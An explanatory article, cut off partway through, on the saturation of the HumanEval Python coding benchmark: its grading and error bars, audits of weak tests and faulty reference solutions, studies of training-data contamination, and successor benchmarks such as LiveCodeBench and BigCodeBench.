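# The saturation of HumanEval and the benchmarks that replaced it

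## HumanEval and its published scores

HumanEval is a benchmark of 164 short Python problems that measures how well language models can program. OpenAI released it in July 2021 together with Codex, a language model further trained on public code from GitHub. For each problem, the model is given a description of a function and writes the function, and the answer counts only if the code works when run. Over the next three years, the large AI developers routinely quoted HumanEval scores when they launched new models. Single-attempt scores rose from 28.8% for the original Codex model to above 90% for the strongest models of 2024. By 2025 the top models scored so close to 100% that their scores were no longer useful for ranking them.

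### What a problem contains and how grading works

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, built the set from hand-written problems. Each one has a function signature (the line that names the function and its inputs), a docstring (a description in plain English placed inside the code), a reference solution and a handful of tests, 7.7 on average. The model receives the signature and the docstring but never the tests. One of the shortest problems begins like this:

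```python
def incr_list(l: list):
    """Return list with elements incremented by 1."""
```

The docstring also has two worked examples. In the first, `[1, 2, 3]` becomes `[2, 3, 4]`. The single line `return [i + 1 for i in l]` completes the function. Codex passed the tests for this problem in about nine out of ten attempts. On a harder problem, which asks for a function to undo a simple letter-rotating code, it succeeded about once in 200 attempts.

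The problems had to be new to avoid contamination, which occurs when a benchmark's problems or solutions, or close variants of them, appear in a model's training data. A model trained on the answers can reproduce them without being able to work them out, and its score then overstates its ability. Codex's training data came from 54 million public GitHub repositories, and GitHub already held solutions to many existing problem collections. Chen and colleagues conceded that writing problems by hand did not guarantee that they were new. It also did little to protect later evaluations, because OpenAI put the benchmark on GitHub, where developers collect training code.

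At the time, most researchers graded generated code by comparing its text with a reference solution, using exact matches or measures such as BLEU, which comes from machine translation and scores the overlap of word sequences. But there are many ways to write a correct program, and text comparison gives lower scores to those that look different from the reference. Chen and colleagues found that the BLEU scores of Codex's right and wrong solutions overlapped heavily, and that wrong programs often scored higher than right ones. They also pointed out that human developers judge code by whether it passes tests. HumanEval therefore counts a problem as solved only if the program passes every test. It runs each program in a sandbox, an isolated environment that keeps untrusted code from damaging the host computer. The grades depend on the quality of the tests, and later audits found some of HumanEval's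 tests weak and some of its reference solutions wrong.

The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems a model solves with a single attempt. Pass@k is the estimated chance that at least one of k attempts at a problem passes all its tests. The obvious way to measure it is to draw k attempts and look, but the result then varies a good deal from one draw to the next. Chen and colleagues drew a larger number n of attempts per problem (200 in their experiments), counted the c attempts that passed, and calculated

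pass@k = average over problems of [1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)]

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a. The fraction is the share of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no correct one, and subtracting it from 1 leaves the share with at least one success.

Suppose a model makes five attempts at a problem and two pass, so n = 5 and c = 2. For k = 1, the formula gives 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. For k = 3, there are ten possible groups of three attempts, and only one consists entirely of failures, so the formula gives 1 − 1/10 = 0.9. Using the success rate of 0.4 to calculate the k = 3 score instead gives 1 − (1 − 0.4)³ = 0.784. Chen and colleagues showed that this simpler method is biased and gives results that are too low on average.

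### The results of 2021

GPT-3, OpenAI's general language model at the time, solved 0% of the problems. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters whose training data included some GitHub code, solved 11.4%. The largest Codex model, with 12 billion parameters, solved 28.8%. Codex-S, a variant that Chen and colleagues then trained on additional standalone functions closer in form to the benchmark's tasks, solved 37.7%.

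Repeated attempts raised scores considerably. With 100 attempts per problem, Codex solved 70.2% of problems according to the paper's abstract (72.3% in the results table), and Codex-S solved 77.5%. These figures assume that someone can identify a working attempt, which in practice requires the tests. Codex-S solved only 44.5% when the researchers chose, from each 100 attempts, the one to which it had assigned the highest average probability.

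Codex's score of 28.8% left plenty of room for improvement, but the tasks were modest, so even a perfect score would not have required advanced programming skill. Chen and colleagues compared some of the tasks to simple software interview questions, and they expected a strong student finishing an introductory computer science course to solve more of them than Codex did.

### The climb from 2021 to 2025

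By March 2023, the leading score was well above Codex-S's 37.7%. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) lists 67.0% for GPT-4 and 48.1% for its predecessor GPT-3.5, compared with 26.2% for Google's PaLM.

HumanEval was still informative enough at that point to be used for forecasting. Before GPT-4 had finished training, OpenAI predicted its results on the benchmark from those of smaller models trained with at most a thousandth as much computing power. The researchers left out the 15 hardest problems, sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty, and fitted a curve relating the logarithm of the pass rate to the amount of computing power. The predictions were close for most groups. The main exception was the easiest group, where GPT-4 did worse than predicted.

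The table lists single-attempt scores by date. The scores for Claude models come from Anthropic's *The Claude 3 Model Family*, a launch report with two later addenda. Most of the scores for OpenAI's models come from *simple-evals*, a code library in which the company published its results.

| Date | Model | pass@1 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2021 | Codex (12 billion parameters) | 28.8% | Chen and colleagues |
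| March 2023 | GPT-4 | 67.0% | OpenAI |
| November 2023 | GPT-4 Turbo (preview) | 83.7% | *simple-evals* |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | 84.9% | Anthropic |
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | 91.0% | *simple-evals* |
| June 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.0% | Anthropic |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | 93.7% | Anthropic |
| January 2025 | o3-mini-high | 97.6% | *simple-evals* |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | 94.5% | *simple-evals* |
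| April 2025 | o4-mini-high | 99.3% | *simple-evals* |

The models whose names begin with "o" are reasoning models, which generate many intermediate steps before they answer, and "high" marks the setting that allows the most steps. From Codex to GPT-4o, the score rose by 62 points in less than three years, leaving only nine points to gain.

The large changes in this table are real, but the small ones are unreliable because developers did not all run the test in the same way. Anthropic reported 90.2% for GPT-4o and 87.1% for GPT-4 Turbo, while OpenAI reported 91.0% and 88.2%. Anthropic listed Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro at 71.9% in its March 2024 report and at 84.1% in the June addendum. A newer version of the model or a different setup could explain the increase, but the tables don't distinguish between these explanations. OpenAI warns in its *simple-evals* notes that results are sensitive to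 prompting. Some testers show the model worked examples first or tell it to play an expert programmer, while OpenAI preferred a plain instruction.

Even the handling of stray characters can affect a score. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) reports that several models wrote otherwise working code containing Unicode characters that Python rejects. The evaluation stripped those characters before running the tests. Without this step, the same answers would have counted as failures.

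### Why scores near the ceiling say little

A benchmark is saturated when the best models score near its ceiling and the differences between them are too small to tell from noise. This commonly happens to successful benchmarks. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) describes a cycle of release, progress and retirement, and reports that scores on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from about 34% in 2021 to 96.8%.

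For HumanEval the noise is easy to calculate. With 164 problems, each one is worth 0.61 percentage points. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger pool of questions that its makers could equally well have used. What one wants to know is the model's score on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a score computed from a limited number of problems. For pass/fail grading it is

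standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score and n the number of problems. At p = 0.95 and n = 164 this comes to about 1.7 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so a score of 95% really means 95% plus or minus roughly 3.3 points. Two models near that level, compared by their totals alone, would have to differ by about 4.7 points, or eight problems, before chance became an unlikely explanation. The whole distance from 95% to a perfect score is five points.

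The noise was larger in 2021. At Codex's score of 28.8%, the same formula gives a standard error of 3.5 points, twice the figure at 95%. But Codex led GPT-J by 17 points, so it was clearly better despite the noise. Since then, the gaps between leading models have shrunk much faster than the noise has.

Comparing two models problem by problem reduces the noise in the difference between their scores. Problems that both models solve or both fail don't contribute to the difference, and since models tend to solve the same problems, this removes most of the variation. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) calculates the effect for HumanEval at a score of 50%, where the noise is greatest. Two models' total scores must differ by 11 points to pass the usual threshold of significance. Comparing problem by problem lowers this to 8 points, and also averaging over many attempts at each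 problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

Wang also found that, as a rule of thumb across many benchmarks, the standard error of a paired difference is about the same as that of a single score when models get one attempt per problem. At a score of 95%, it would again be 1.7 points, and the smallest detectable difference would be about 3.3 points. An exact count gives a similar threshold. If one model solves every problem on which the two differ, the difference is significant only if there are at least six such problems, or 3.7 points.

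So careful testing can recover some information from a nearly saturated benchmark. But the launch tables contain only totals, so readers cannot pair the models' results question by question. In an example with invented scores, Miller gives two models 83.6% and 86.7% on HumanEval. Even after pairing, the interval for the difference runs from 7.2 points in favour of the second model to 1.0 in favour of the first. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for such comparisons, points out that repeated runs of a single model can differ by more than the published gap between two models.

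Some orderings in OpenAI's table look odd. GPT-4.5, a large model from February 2025, scored 88.6%, below the 91.0% of GPT-4o from nine months earlier, but that gap is well within the noise. More strangely, the reasoning model o3 scored 88.4% at its highest setting, while the smaller o4-mini scored 95.9% at its lowest, although o3 was ahead of it on the table's general-knowledge, science and mathematics tests. A difference of 7.5 points is too large to put down to chance, even when one compares totals. o3 also scored between 87.3% and 88.4% at all three of its settings, which suggests a systematic cause. The most likely cause is a mismatch between the form of o3's answers and the grading program, though OpenAI offers no explanation. If so, something other than programming skill changed o3's score by more than the difference between the scores of GPT-4o and o3-mini-high.

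### When developers stopped reporting it

Anthropic moved from HumanEval to SWE-bench Verified in about eight months. In June 2024 it launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet with HumanEval as its headline measure of coding ability. In October it reported that the upgraded model scored 93.7% on HumanEval and 49.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a new test made from real problem reports in existing software projects. The lower score left far more room for improvement. The text of Anthropic's next major launch announcement, *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*, features SWE-bench Verified and does not mention HumanEval. Epoch AI's *Claude 3.7 Sonnet* page dates that release to February 24, 2025.

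OpenAI kept publishing HumanEval scores somewhat longer. Its table has no score for the full o1 model, but has one for each model the company released in April 2025. In July 2025 OpenAI announced that it would no longer update *simple-evals* with new models or results. This ended its published HumanEval series, but the notice covered nearly the whole collection and gave no reason, so it does not show what OpenAI thought of the benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that a developer may leave out a test for reasons of cost or marketing, and that a missing score alone does not establish saturation. The evidence that HumanEval is saturated comes from the published scores and their error bars.

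*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of AI-assisted programming, reports that frontier models score at least 95% on HumanEval and on MBPP, a similar set of 974 short tasks that Google published in 2021. The review attributes most of the remaining errors to flaws in the datasets.

HumanEval still separates weaker models. In OpenAI's table, Meta's Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters score 72.6%, 80.5% and 89.0%. Researchers were still using the benchmark in 2026 to compare small open models, as in the EngGPT2 evaluation. They also used it for purposes other than comparing scores. *How Generation Architecture Shapes Code Complexity in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) examines how different arrangements of cooperating models affect the complexity of code, using 1,968 solutions generated for HumanEval's 164 problems. The researchers chose HumanEval because its specifications and grading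 are fixed, and for that purpose it hardly matters that the best models can solve nearly all of the problems.

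## Audits and contamination tests of HumanEval

A HumanEval score above 90% can reflect skill at short Python problems, tests too weak to catch wrong programs, or memory of answers seen in training. Researchers checked the grading by adding tests and counting how many accepted programs then failed. They checked for memory by deliberately training models on the answers, or by rewriting the problems so that a memorised answer would be less useful.

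### Stricter tests

Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023) published the best-known audit of HumanEval's grading in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*. They used EvalPlus, a tool that generates extra tests for an existing benchmark, to add tests to HumanEval's 164 problems, and called the result HumanEval+.

The researchers first showed ChatGPT each problem's reference solution and a few existing test inputs, and asked it for inputs that would test difficult cases, which gave about 30 per problem. A program then produced up to 1,000 more by making small changes suited to the type of data, such as raising or lowering a number by one, repeating or removing an item in a list, or cutting a piece out of a string. For 83 of the problems, the researchers also wrote conditions for a valid input, such as that a number must be positive, and discarded inputs that broke them. They got the correct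 output for each input by running reference solutions that they had rewritten and checked themselves. A model's program passes only if its output matches the reference solution's output on every input.

The average number of tests per problem rose from 9.6 to 764.1. The original average overstates coverage of a typical problem, because four very simple problems have more than 100 randomly generated checks each. Without those four, the original average is 7.3.

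The original tests missed, for example, a bug in ChatGPT's solution to problem 58, which asks for the elements that two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. The program sorted the elements and then turned the list into a set, a Python data type that does not preserve order. It passed the original tests because the elements happened to come out in the right order, but it failed an added test in which both lists were `[6, 8, 1]`.

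Liu and colleagues graded 26 models with both sets of tests. The table shows six of them, with one attempt per problem.

| Model | Original tests | HumanEval+ | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.4% | 76.2% | 20 |
| ChatGPT | 73.2% | 63.4% | 16 |
| WizardCoder-CodeLlama (34 billion parameters) | 73.2% | 64.6% | 14 |
| Phind-CodeLlama (34 billion) | 71.3% | 67.1% | 7 |
| CodeLlama (34 billion) | 51.8% | 42.7% | 15 |
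| StarCoder (15 billion) | 34.1% | 29.3% | 8 |

GPT-4's 88.4% is far above OpenAI's own figure of 67.0%, perhaps because of a newer model version or a different prompt. About one in seven of the 145 solutions that passed the original tests turned out to be wrong. Sampling noise cannot explain the difference in results, because both sets of tests graded the same programs. Some of the failures may be debatable, since Liu and colleagues also found that many problem descriptions didn't specify clearly enough how a function should handle unusual inputs.

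There is less evidence that the weak tests distorted rankings. ChatGPT tied with WizardCoder-CodeLlama and beat Phind-CodeLlama on the original tests, but fell behind both on HumanEval+. It trailed them by only two and six problems respectively, or 1.2 and 3.7 points, which is within the noise for a benchmark of this size.

Most of the 764 tests were redundant. Liu and colleagues also built a smaller version with about 16 tests per problem, choosing mainly tests that had caught wrong programs from other models. GPT-4 scored 78.0% on it and ChatGPT 65.2%, each within two points of its score on the full set. So about twice as many tests per problem as HumanEval had, chosen to cover the right cases, would have caught most of these errors.

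### Faulty reference solutions

Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 (11%) of HumanEval's original reference solutions while rewriting them. Five failed on edge cases such as an empty list, ten had wrong logic, and three were too slow on reasonably sized inputs.

One of the ten is problem 124, which asks for a function that checks whether a date is valid. The reference solution tests the months with 30 days like this, and rejects the date if the condition is true:

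```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
```

The author evidently meant to reject a date if the month is one of these four and the day is out of range. But Python evaluates `and` before `or`, so the line means "(the month is one of these four and the day is below 1) or the day is above 30". For 31 December 1999, the part in brackets is false because December is not in the list, but 31 is above 30, so the function rejects the date. It rejects the 31st of any month for the same reason. Brackets around `day < 1 or day > 30` would fix it.

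Many models have scored above 89%, which would be the maximum if a faulty reference solution made a problem unsolvable. They can do so because the original benchmark mostly grades programs against fixed expected outputs, not against the reference solution. A mistake in the reference solution affects a score only if one of the tests exercises it. None of the original tests for problem 124 does, so a correct program passes, as would one with the same misplaced logic. The three slow reference solutions don't make their problems unsolvable either, since a slow program can still give the right answers.

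A test with a wrong expected output would be more serious, because it would fail correct programs and pass only those that repeated the mistake. OpenAI reported a score of 99.3% for o4-mini-high in 2025, which corresponds to about one failed problem. Either there are hardly any such tests, or models have learned to give the wrong answers that pass them.

### Training on reworded problems

In 2023, developers commonly guarded against contamination by searching their training data for passages that overlapped with a benchmark. OpenAI had counted a shared run of 13 words as contamination for GPT-3, and a shared run of 50 characters for GPT-4. Yang, Chiang and colleagues showed in *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) that such filters can miss material that greatly raises scores.

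They used a strong language model to rewrite HumanEval's problems and solutions with different names, a different coding style and sometimes a few lines of code that do nothing. They also translated the solutions into C, JavaScript, Rust, Go and Java. Then they trained two sizes of CodeLlama, an open coding model from Meta, on this material and tested both on the original benchmark.

| Additional training material | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
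|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9% | 36.0% |
| The original test set | 100% | 100% |
| Reworded Python versions | 67.7% | 81.1% |
| Translations into C | 45.7% | 48.2% |
| Translations into all five languages | 59.8% | 67.1% |

The larger CodeLlama model beat GPT-4's published score of 67.0% after training on the reworded Python, and matched it after training on translations that contained no Python.

Yang and colleagues tested the filters on 100 pairs of a HumanEval problem and its reworded version, and on 100 random pairs. They scored each detection method by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a method flags most of the true copies and few of the random pairs. A search for shared runs of ten words scored 1 on exact copies and 0 on reworded ones. The 0 is partly due to the rewording procedure, which checked each new version against a detector of this kind and tried again if the detector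 caught it. The researchers' own method finds the training passages closest in meaning to a test problem, then asks GPT-4 whether any of them is a reworded copy. It scored between 0.97 and 1.

This experiment shows how much contamination could raise a score, but it is little evidence of how much contamination did raise the scores of commercial models. CodeLlama's additional training consisted entirely of reworded test material, while a commercial model's training data would contain a few such passages among billions of lines of code.

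Yang and colleagues applied their method to public training datasets and found close variants of 31 HumanEval problems (18.9%) in a sample of The Stack, a large collection of code, and of 14 problems (8.5%) in a sample of RedPajama. They also cite OpenAI's finding that 25% of HumanEval had appeared in GPT-4's training data. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 exercises that an OpenAI model generated, contained variants of 21 problems (12.8%). Developers who train on another model's output can therefore include test problems in their data without copying the benchmark.

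Some of these matches are probably coincidences. One HumanEval problem is to write a function that adds up the numbers from 1 to n, and CodeAlpaca includes the same exercise. Programming courses have set this exercise for decades, so its presence in CodeAlpaca does not show that it leaked from HumanEval. The effect on the score is much the same either way, because the model has been trained on a test problem. It is hard to distinguish contamination from ordinary learning when the problems are this elementary.

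### Rewriting the problems

Outsiders can rarely search a commercial model's training data, but they can change the problems and see whether the model still solves them. *DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) kept each problem's algorithm and replaced the story around it. It used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to propose a setting such as banking or healthcare, give each input a meaning in that setting, rewrite the description to fit, and check that the original reference solution still solved the problem. For instance, a task to split a string into words became one in which the developer of a recommendation system has to break users' posts into words to find keywords.

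The researchers first tried this on models they had contaminated on purpose. Llama-3.2-1B, a small open model from Meta, solved 22% of the original problems within three attempts before it was trained on HumanEval and 82% afterward. The training did not help on rewritten problems, where the model saw a different rewrite on each of the three attempts and its score fell from 17% to 13%. A model three times the size rose from 35% to 88% on the originals and fell from 31% to 24% on the rewrites.

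The method is less conclusive for models whose training history is unknown. Six models that the researchers had not contaminated also did worse on the rewrites, by 4 to 11 points. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, fell from 72% to 64%. These models may have seen HumanEval during their original training, but the rewrites also have flaws that would lower the score of a model that had never seen the benchmark. When the researchers checked a sample by hand, about 5% of the new descriptions were inconsistent with the original problem, and some contained so much extra information that they could confuse a reader.

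Chen, Pusarla and Ray therefore looked for models whose scores dropped more than those of similarly scoring models. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, an open coding model from Alibaba, stood out, and they suggest it may be contaminated. Among more than a dozen models, one could fall outside a 95% range by chance, but this model did so on both HumanEval and MBPP.

A small drop in score on reworded problems doesn't show that a model is uncontaminated either. Training CodeLlama on reworded problems had raised its scores on the originals, even when the reworded problems were in another programming language. A model trained on many variants of a problem may well solve a new variant because it resembles them.

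A lower score on a rewritten problem is even weaker evidence of memorization if the rewrite also makes the problem harder. In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) built EvoEval by having GPT-4 turn HumanEval problems into new ones in several ways, and tested 51 models on it. Scores fell by an average of 39.4% relative to the original scores, but the drop depended heavily on the kind of change. It was 78.1% for problems that combined two originals and 58.7% for problems with added requirements. Both changes require more work, so a model with no memory of HumanEval would also do worse on these problems.

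Two other changes come closer to testing memory. One altered problems slightly while keeping their difficulty roughly the same, for example by asking for a count of only lowercase vowels instead of all vowels. Scores fell by 24.0% compared with the same models' results on the original versions of those 100 problems. The drop is only 5.0% against the full benchmark, because those 100 problems were easier than the rest. A model that reproduces a memorized answer would fail this way, but so would one that overlooks details in the prompt.

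The other change reworded the description to make it longer or shorter without changing the task. Models tuned to follow instructions lost 3.4% and 4.0% of their scores, while base models, which lacked this tuning, gained slightly. Xia and colleagues took this as a sign that the tuned models had adapted too closely to HumanEval's exact wording. But the loss was small, and if the models of 2024 had depended mainly on recognising the original text, rewording should have lowered their scores far more.

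### Results from 2026

Lenient tests explain much less of recent models' HumanEval scores than they did of GPT-4's in 2023. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code*, Haeri and Ghelichi (2026) had five models attempt 24 problems, spread evenly across HumanEval, three times each, and graded the answers with the stricter EvalPlus tests. The error rate on first drafts was 3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 8% for GPT-5.3-codex, and 12% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. Across all five models, 22 of 360 programs failed, mostly because of ordinary mistakes such as a loop that stopped one number too early. The sample is small enough that failing one problem all three times adds four points to a model's error rate. But if these models owed their high scores to lenient tests, many more of their programs should have failed the strict ones.

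These results cannot rule out memorisation, because HumanEval+ adds tests to the original HumanEval problems. A model that has memorised a correct solution will pass whether there are seven tests or 764.

The results also apply only to problems with clear descriptions. In the same study, GPT-5.3-codex and Gemini 3.5 Flash got 50% and 67% of their first drafts wrong on 12 short tasks the researchers wrote. The descriptions deliberately left out edge cases, such as what a function should do when its lower limit is above its upper one. Some of these failures are debatable, since the models were not given the rules they broke. But programmers often have to work from incomplete descriptions, and HumanEval hardly tests this.

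By October 2026, HumanEval+ was also close to saturation. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026) reports scores of 96.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 96.1% for Gemma 4 31B, a much smaller open model from Google. On programming contests held after both models' training cutoffs, Opus scored 69.8% and Gemma 27.7%. The contests are much harder than HumanEval, so the lower scores don't prove memorisation. But the gap between the two models shows that models with nearly equal HumanEval+ scores can differ greatly in programming skill.

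Kadam mainly studied techniques meant to improve generated code, such as having a model plan its program first or revise it afterwards. On HumanEval+, many of them made the two strongest models less accurate. Five of them lowered Gemma 4 31B's score by 3.8 to 11.1 points. On the later contests, none of the techniques changed any model's score by more than the margin of error, which was about six points. Small losses could therefore have gone unnoticed, but losses as large as the biggest ones on HumanEval+ would have shown up.

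Contamination could explain the difference. If a model already remembers a correct answer, asking it to plan or revise can only lead it away from that answer, which can't happen on a new problem. But a score of 96% can also fall much further than it can rise, whatever the reason it is high. Consistent with this second explanation, the techniques raised the HumanEval+ score of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model that started at 81.3%. Kadam concludes that the data cannot distinguish between the two explanations, because no model came near the maximum score on the contests. A fairer comparison would need new, unpublished problems as easy as HumanEval's.

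## Three replacement designs and what they measured

Between October 2023 and June 2024, three groups of researchers released benchmarks that each addressed a different fault in HumanEval. LiveCodeBench uses dated contest problems, so testers can leave out any that a model might have seen in training. BigCodeBench's tasks depend on software libraries, while most of HumanEval's problems need only basic Python. SWE-bench requires a model to fix a problem in an existing software project.

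### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) takes its problems from programming contests, which regularly produce new ones, and uses the contest dates to guard against contamination. Testers can score a model using only problems published after its training cutoff, the date after which nothing was added to its training data. If the developer hasn't disclosed a cutoff, testers use the model's release date instead.

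The 2024 paper covers 511 problems from May 2023 to May 2024. Of these, 267 came from the contest site AtCoder, 235 from LeetCode and 9 from Codeforces. The researchers left out the hardest problems, because problems that no model can solve don't help compare models. They also left out problems with several correct answers, because the grading program would mark some correct solutions wrong.

One problem gives a list of positive numbers and asks how many of its entries belong to the most frequent values. For `[1, 3, 3, 4, 4]`, the answer is 4, because 3 and 4 each appear twice. The model's program has to pass a set of hidden tests, about 17 per problem on average. AtCoder publishes its tests but LeetCode does not, so the researchers had GPT-4 Turbo write small programs that generate test inputs for the LeetCode problems.

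These problems were much harder for 2024 models than HumanEval's. The *LiveCodeBench* reference page on systems-analysis.ru lists the paper's scores on problems published after August 2023. GPT-4o solved 88.3% of the easy problems, 33.2% of the medium ones and 4.2% of the hard ones. Its overall score, the unweighted average of these three figures, was 41.9%, compared with 91.0% on HumanEval.

LiveCodeBench has three tasks besides writing code: repairing a program that failed, predicting what a given program will output, and predicting the correct output for a given input from the problem description alone. In the conference version of *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) found correlations above 0.88 between models' scores on every pair of tasks. Most later users report only the score for writing code.

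### Scores before and after the cutoff

The most striking evidence of contamination came from a 33-billion-parameter base coding model by the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none of those from September 2023, which Jain and colleagues give as the model's release month. GPT-4o scored lower on LeetCode problems published after November 2023, its official cutoff. Codestral, the French company Mistral's coding model, solved 36.5% of the problems published up to January 2024 and 28.3% of the later ones.

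The drops in score fit memorised LeetCode solutions better than a general rise in difficulty. GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large did about equally well from month to month, but their scores should have fallen too if the problems had become much harder. The scores of the affected models also stayed fairly stable on AtCoder. The monthly figures are noisy, though. With about 40 LeetCode problems in each two-month window, the standard error can reach eight points, so only large drops like DeepSeek's are convincing by themselves.

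Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, repeated the comparison with a control for difficulty. They calculated how far a model's score fell between problems from the 160 days before its cutoff and problems from the 160 days after. Then they subtracted the fall for models whose cutoffs came after all the problems. Those models could have been trained on every problem, so a change in their scores at the first model's cutoff should reflect the problems themselves.

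GPT-4o still showed an extra drop at its cutoff. GPT-5 Mini and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, showed differences of only 0.5 and −0.2 points, with a margin of error of roughly seven points either way, so a small effect remains possible. The estimate for GPT-5 was −11.9 points, the opposite of what contamination would cause, which suggests that the control models were a poor match for it. The evidence of contamination is therefore good for some models from 2023 and 2024, but it is not enough to assume contamination in every later model. *Towards Comprehensive Benchmarking Infrastructure for LLMs In Software Engineering* (Rodriguez-Cardenas, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises the drop on LiveCodeBench after training cutoffs as 15–20%, but a single range does not show these differences between models.

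### The comparison with HumanEval+

Jain and colleagues also compared models' scores on LiveCodeBench's easy problems with those on HumanEval+, a version of HumanEval with stricter tests, and found a correlation of only 0.72. Some models did about equally well on both, while others did well on HumanEval+ but much worse on LiveCodeBench. The models in the second group were mostly open models fine-tuned to follow instructions.

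A DeepSeek model with 1.3 billion parameters scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on LiveCodeBench's easy contest problems. It beat Command R+, a model about 100 times its size, on HumanEval+ but did far worse than Command R+ on the easy contest problems. DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter instruction model trailed GPT-4 Turbo by 4.3 points on HumanEval+ and by 16.2 points on LiveCodeBench.

Jain and colleagues suggest that the second group was overfitted to HumanEval, meaning that its training had improved its HumanEval score more than its general programming ability. This can happen even if a model never trained on the test problems. A model trained on thousands of short Python exercises may become good at them and remain poor at contest problems. Either way, a high HumanEval+ score poorly predicted how these models would do on other problems.

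### What happened when the updates stopped

LiveCodeBench grew from 400 problems in its first release to 1,055 in its sixth, which covers contests up to April 2025. As of 10 July 2026, systems-analysis.ru reported no later release. *ODSA* (2026), a paper from November, still describes the sixth as the latest.

Selecting problems by date protects a benchmark from contamination only if some of the problems are newer than the model's training data. A model with a January 2025 cutoff can still be tested on LiveCodeBench problems from contests held between February and April. GPT-5.5 has a documented cutoff of December 2025, by which time every LiveCodeBench problem had been public for at least eight months, so no range of dates can give it a clean test.

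The protection also weakens before it disappears, because fewer problems are new enough to use. The last update added 175 problems. With that many, a score of 50% has a standard error of 3.8 points, about the same as on all of HumanEval. *Planning-Coding Separation in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) used these 175 problems in November 2026, partly because recent problems reduce concerns about contamination. By then the newest were about 19 months old.

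Scores on *LiveCodeBench* had meanwhile approached the ceiling. On the 1 September 2026 leaderboard from Vals AI, a company that tests models independently, Claude Fable 5.1 leads with 90.5% and the tenth model is 2.7 points behind. The benchmark has just over 1,000 problems, so that gap is about the smallest difference between two totals that can be distinguished from chance. The November 2024 version of GPT-4o scores 43.4%. Vals AI has archived the benchmark as saturated and no longer runs it on new models.

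LiveCodeBench scores vary more with the testing method than they do between the leading models. Vals AI gives Google's Gemini 3 Pro 86.4%, while Artificial Analysis gives the model's preview version 91.7%. Contamination and real progress on contest problems may both have contributed to these high scores, and LiveCodeBench can no longer separate their effects for the newest models.

### LiveCodeBench Pro

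Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) criticised LiveCodeBench for weak tests that let wrong programs pass and for unbalanced difficulty. Their replacement, LiveCodeBench Pro, launched with 584 problems from Codeforces and from the leading international contests for university and school students. They left out LeetCode, whose problems they considered easier and especially prone to contamination. They also collected each problem while its contest was under way, before solutions appeared online.

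The benchmark sorts its problems by Codeforces rating. A contestant has an even chance of solving a problem whose rating matches their own. Problems rated up to 2,000 count as easy, those above 2,000 and up to 3,000 as medium, and those above 3,000 as hard. More than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve the hard ones.

The best model at launch, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which both score above 90% on HumanEval, solved 9.9% and 14.1% of the easy problems and none of the medium or hard ones. Zheng and colleagues had contest medallists examine 125 failed programs from o3-mini and 125 from human contestants with similar ratings. The model failed mostly because it chose a wrong approach, and it was comparatively good at turning an approach into working code. HumanEval's problems rarely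 require much thought about the approach, so they mainly test writing the code, which models were already good at.

Scores on the new benchmark rose quickly. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (September 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro solved 78.2% of LiveCodeBench Pro problems with a single attempt at each. That figure combines all difficulty levels, so it does not show how many hard problems the model solved.

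LiveCodeBench Pro is no longer updated either. According to Kadam, it received new problems every quarter until a last public set from July to September 2025. To test 2026 models on unseen problems, Kadam had to apply the same procedure to later contests, which clearly separated the two models that had nearly tied on HumanEval+. Dated problems still worked as a defence in 2026, but only for testers willing to collect new ones.

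Even a well-maintained contest benchmark covers a narrow part of programming. Each problem is self-contained and states exactly what the program must do. Contestants rarely need outside libraries, and they never have to understand someone else's code.

### BigCodeBench

Professional programmers seldom write everything from scratch, relying instead on libraries, which are collections of ready-made code for jobs such as drawing charts or fetching web pages. BigCodeBench, released on 18 June 2024, tests whether models can use libraries too. Its tasks are similar in form to HumanEval's but have more complex instructions and more varied library calls, according to the developers' project description, as reproduced by the software index Ecosyste.ms.

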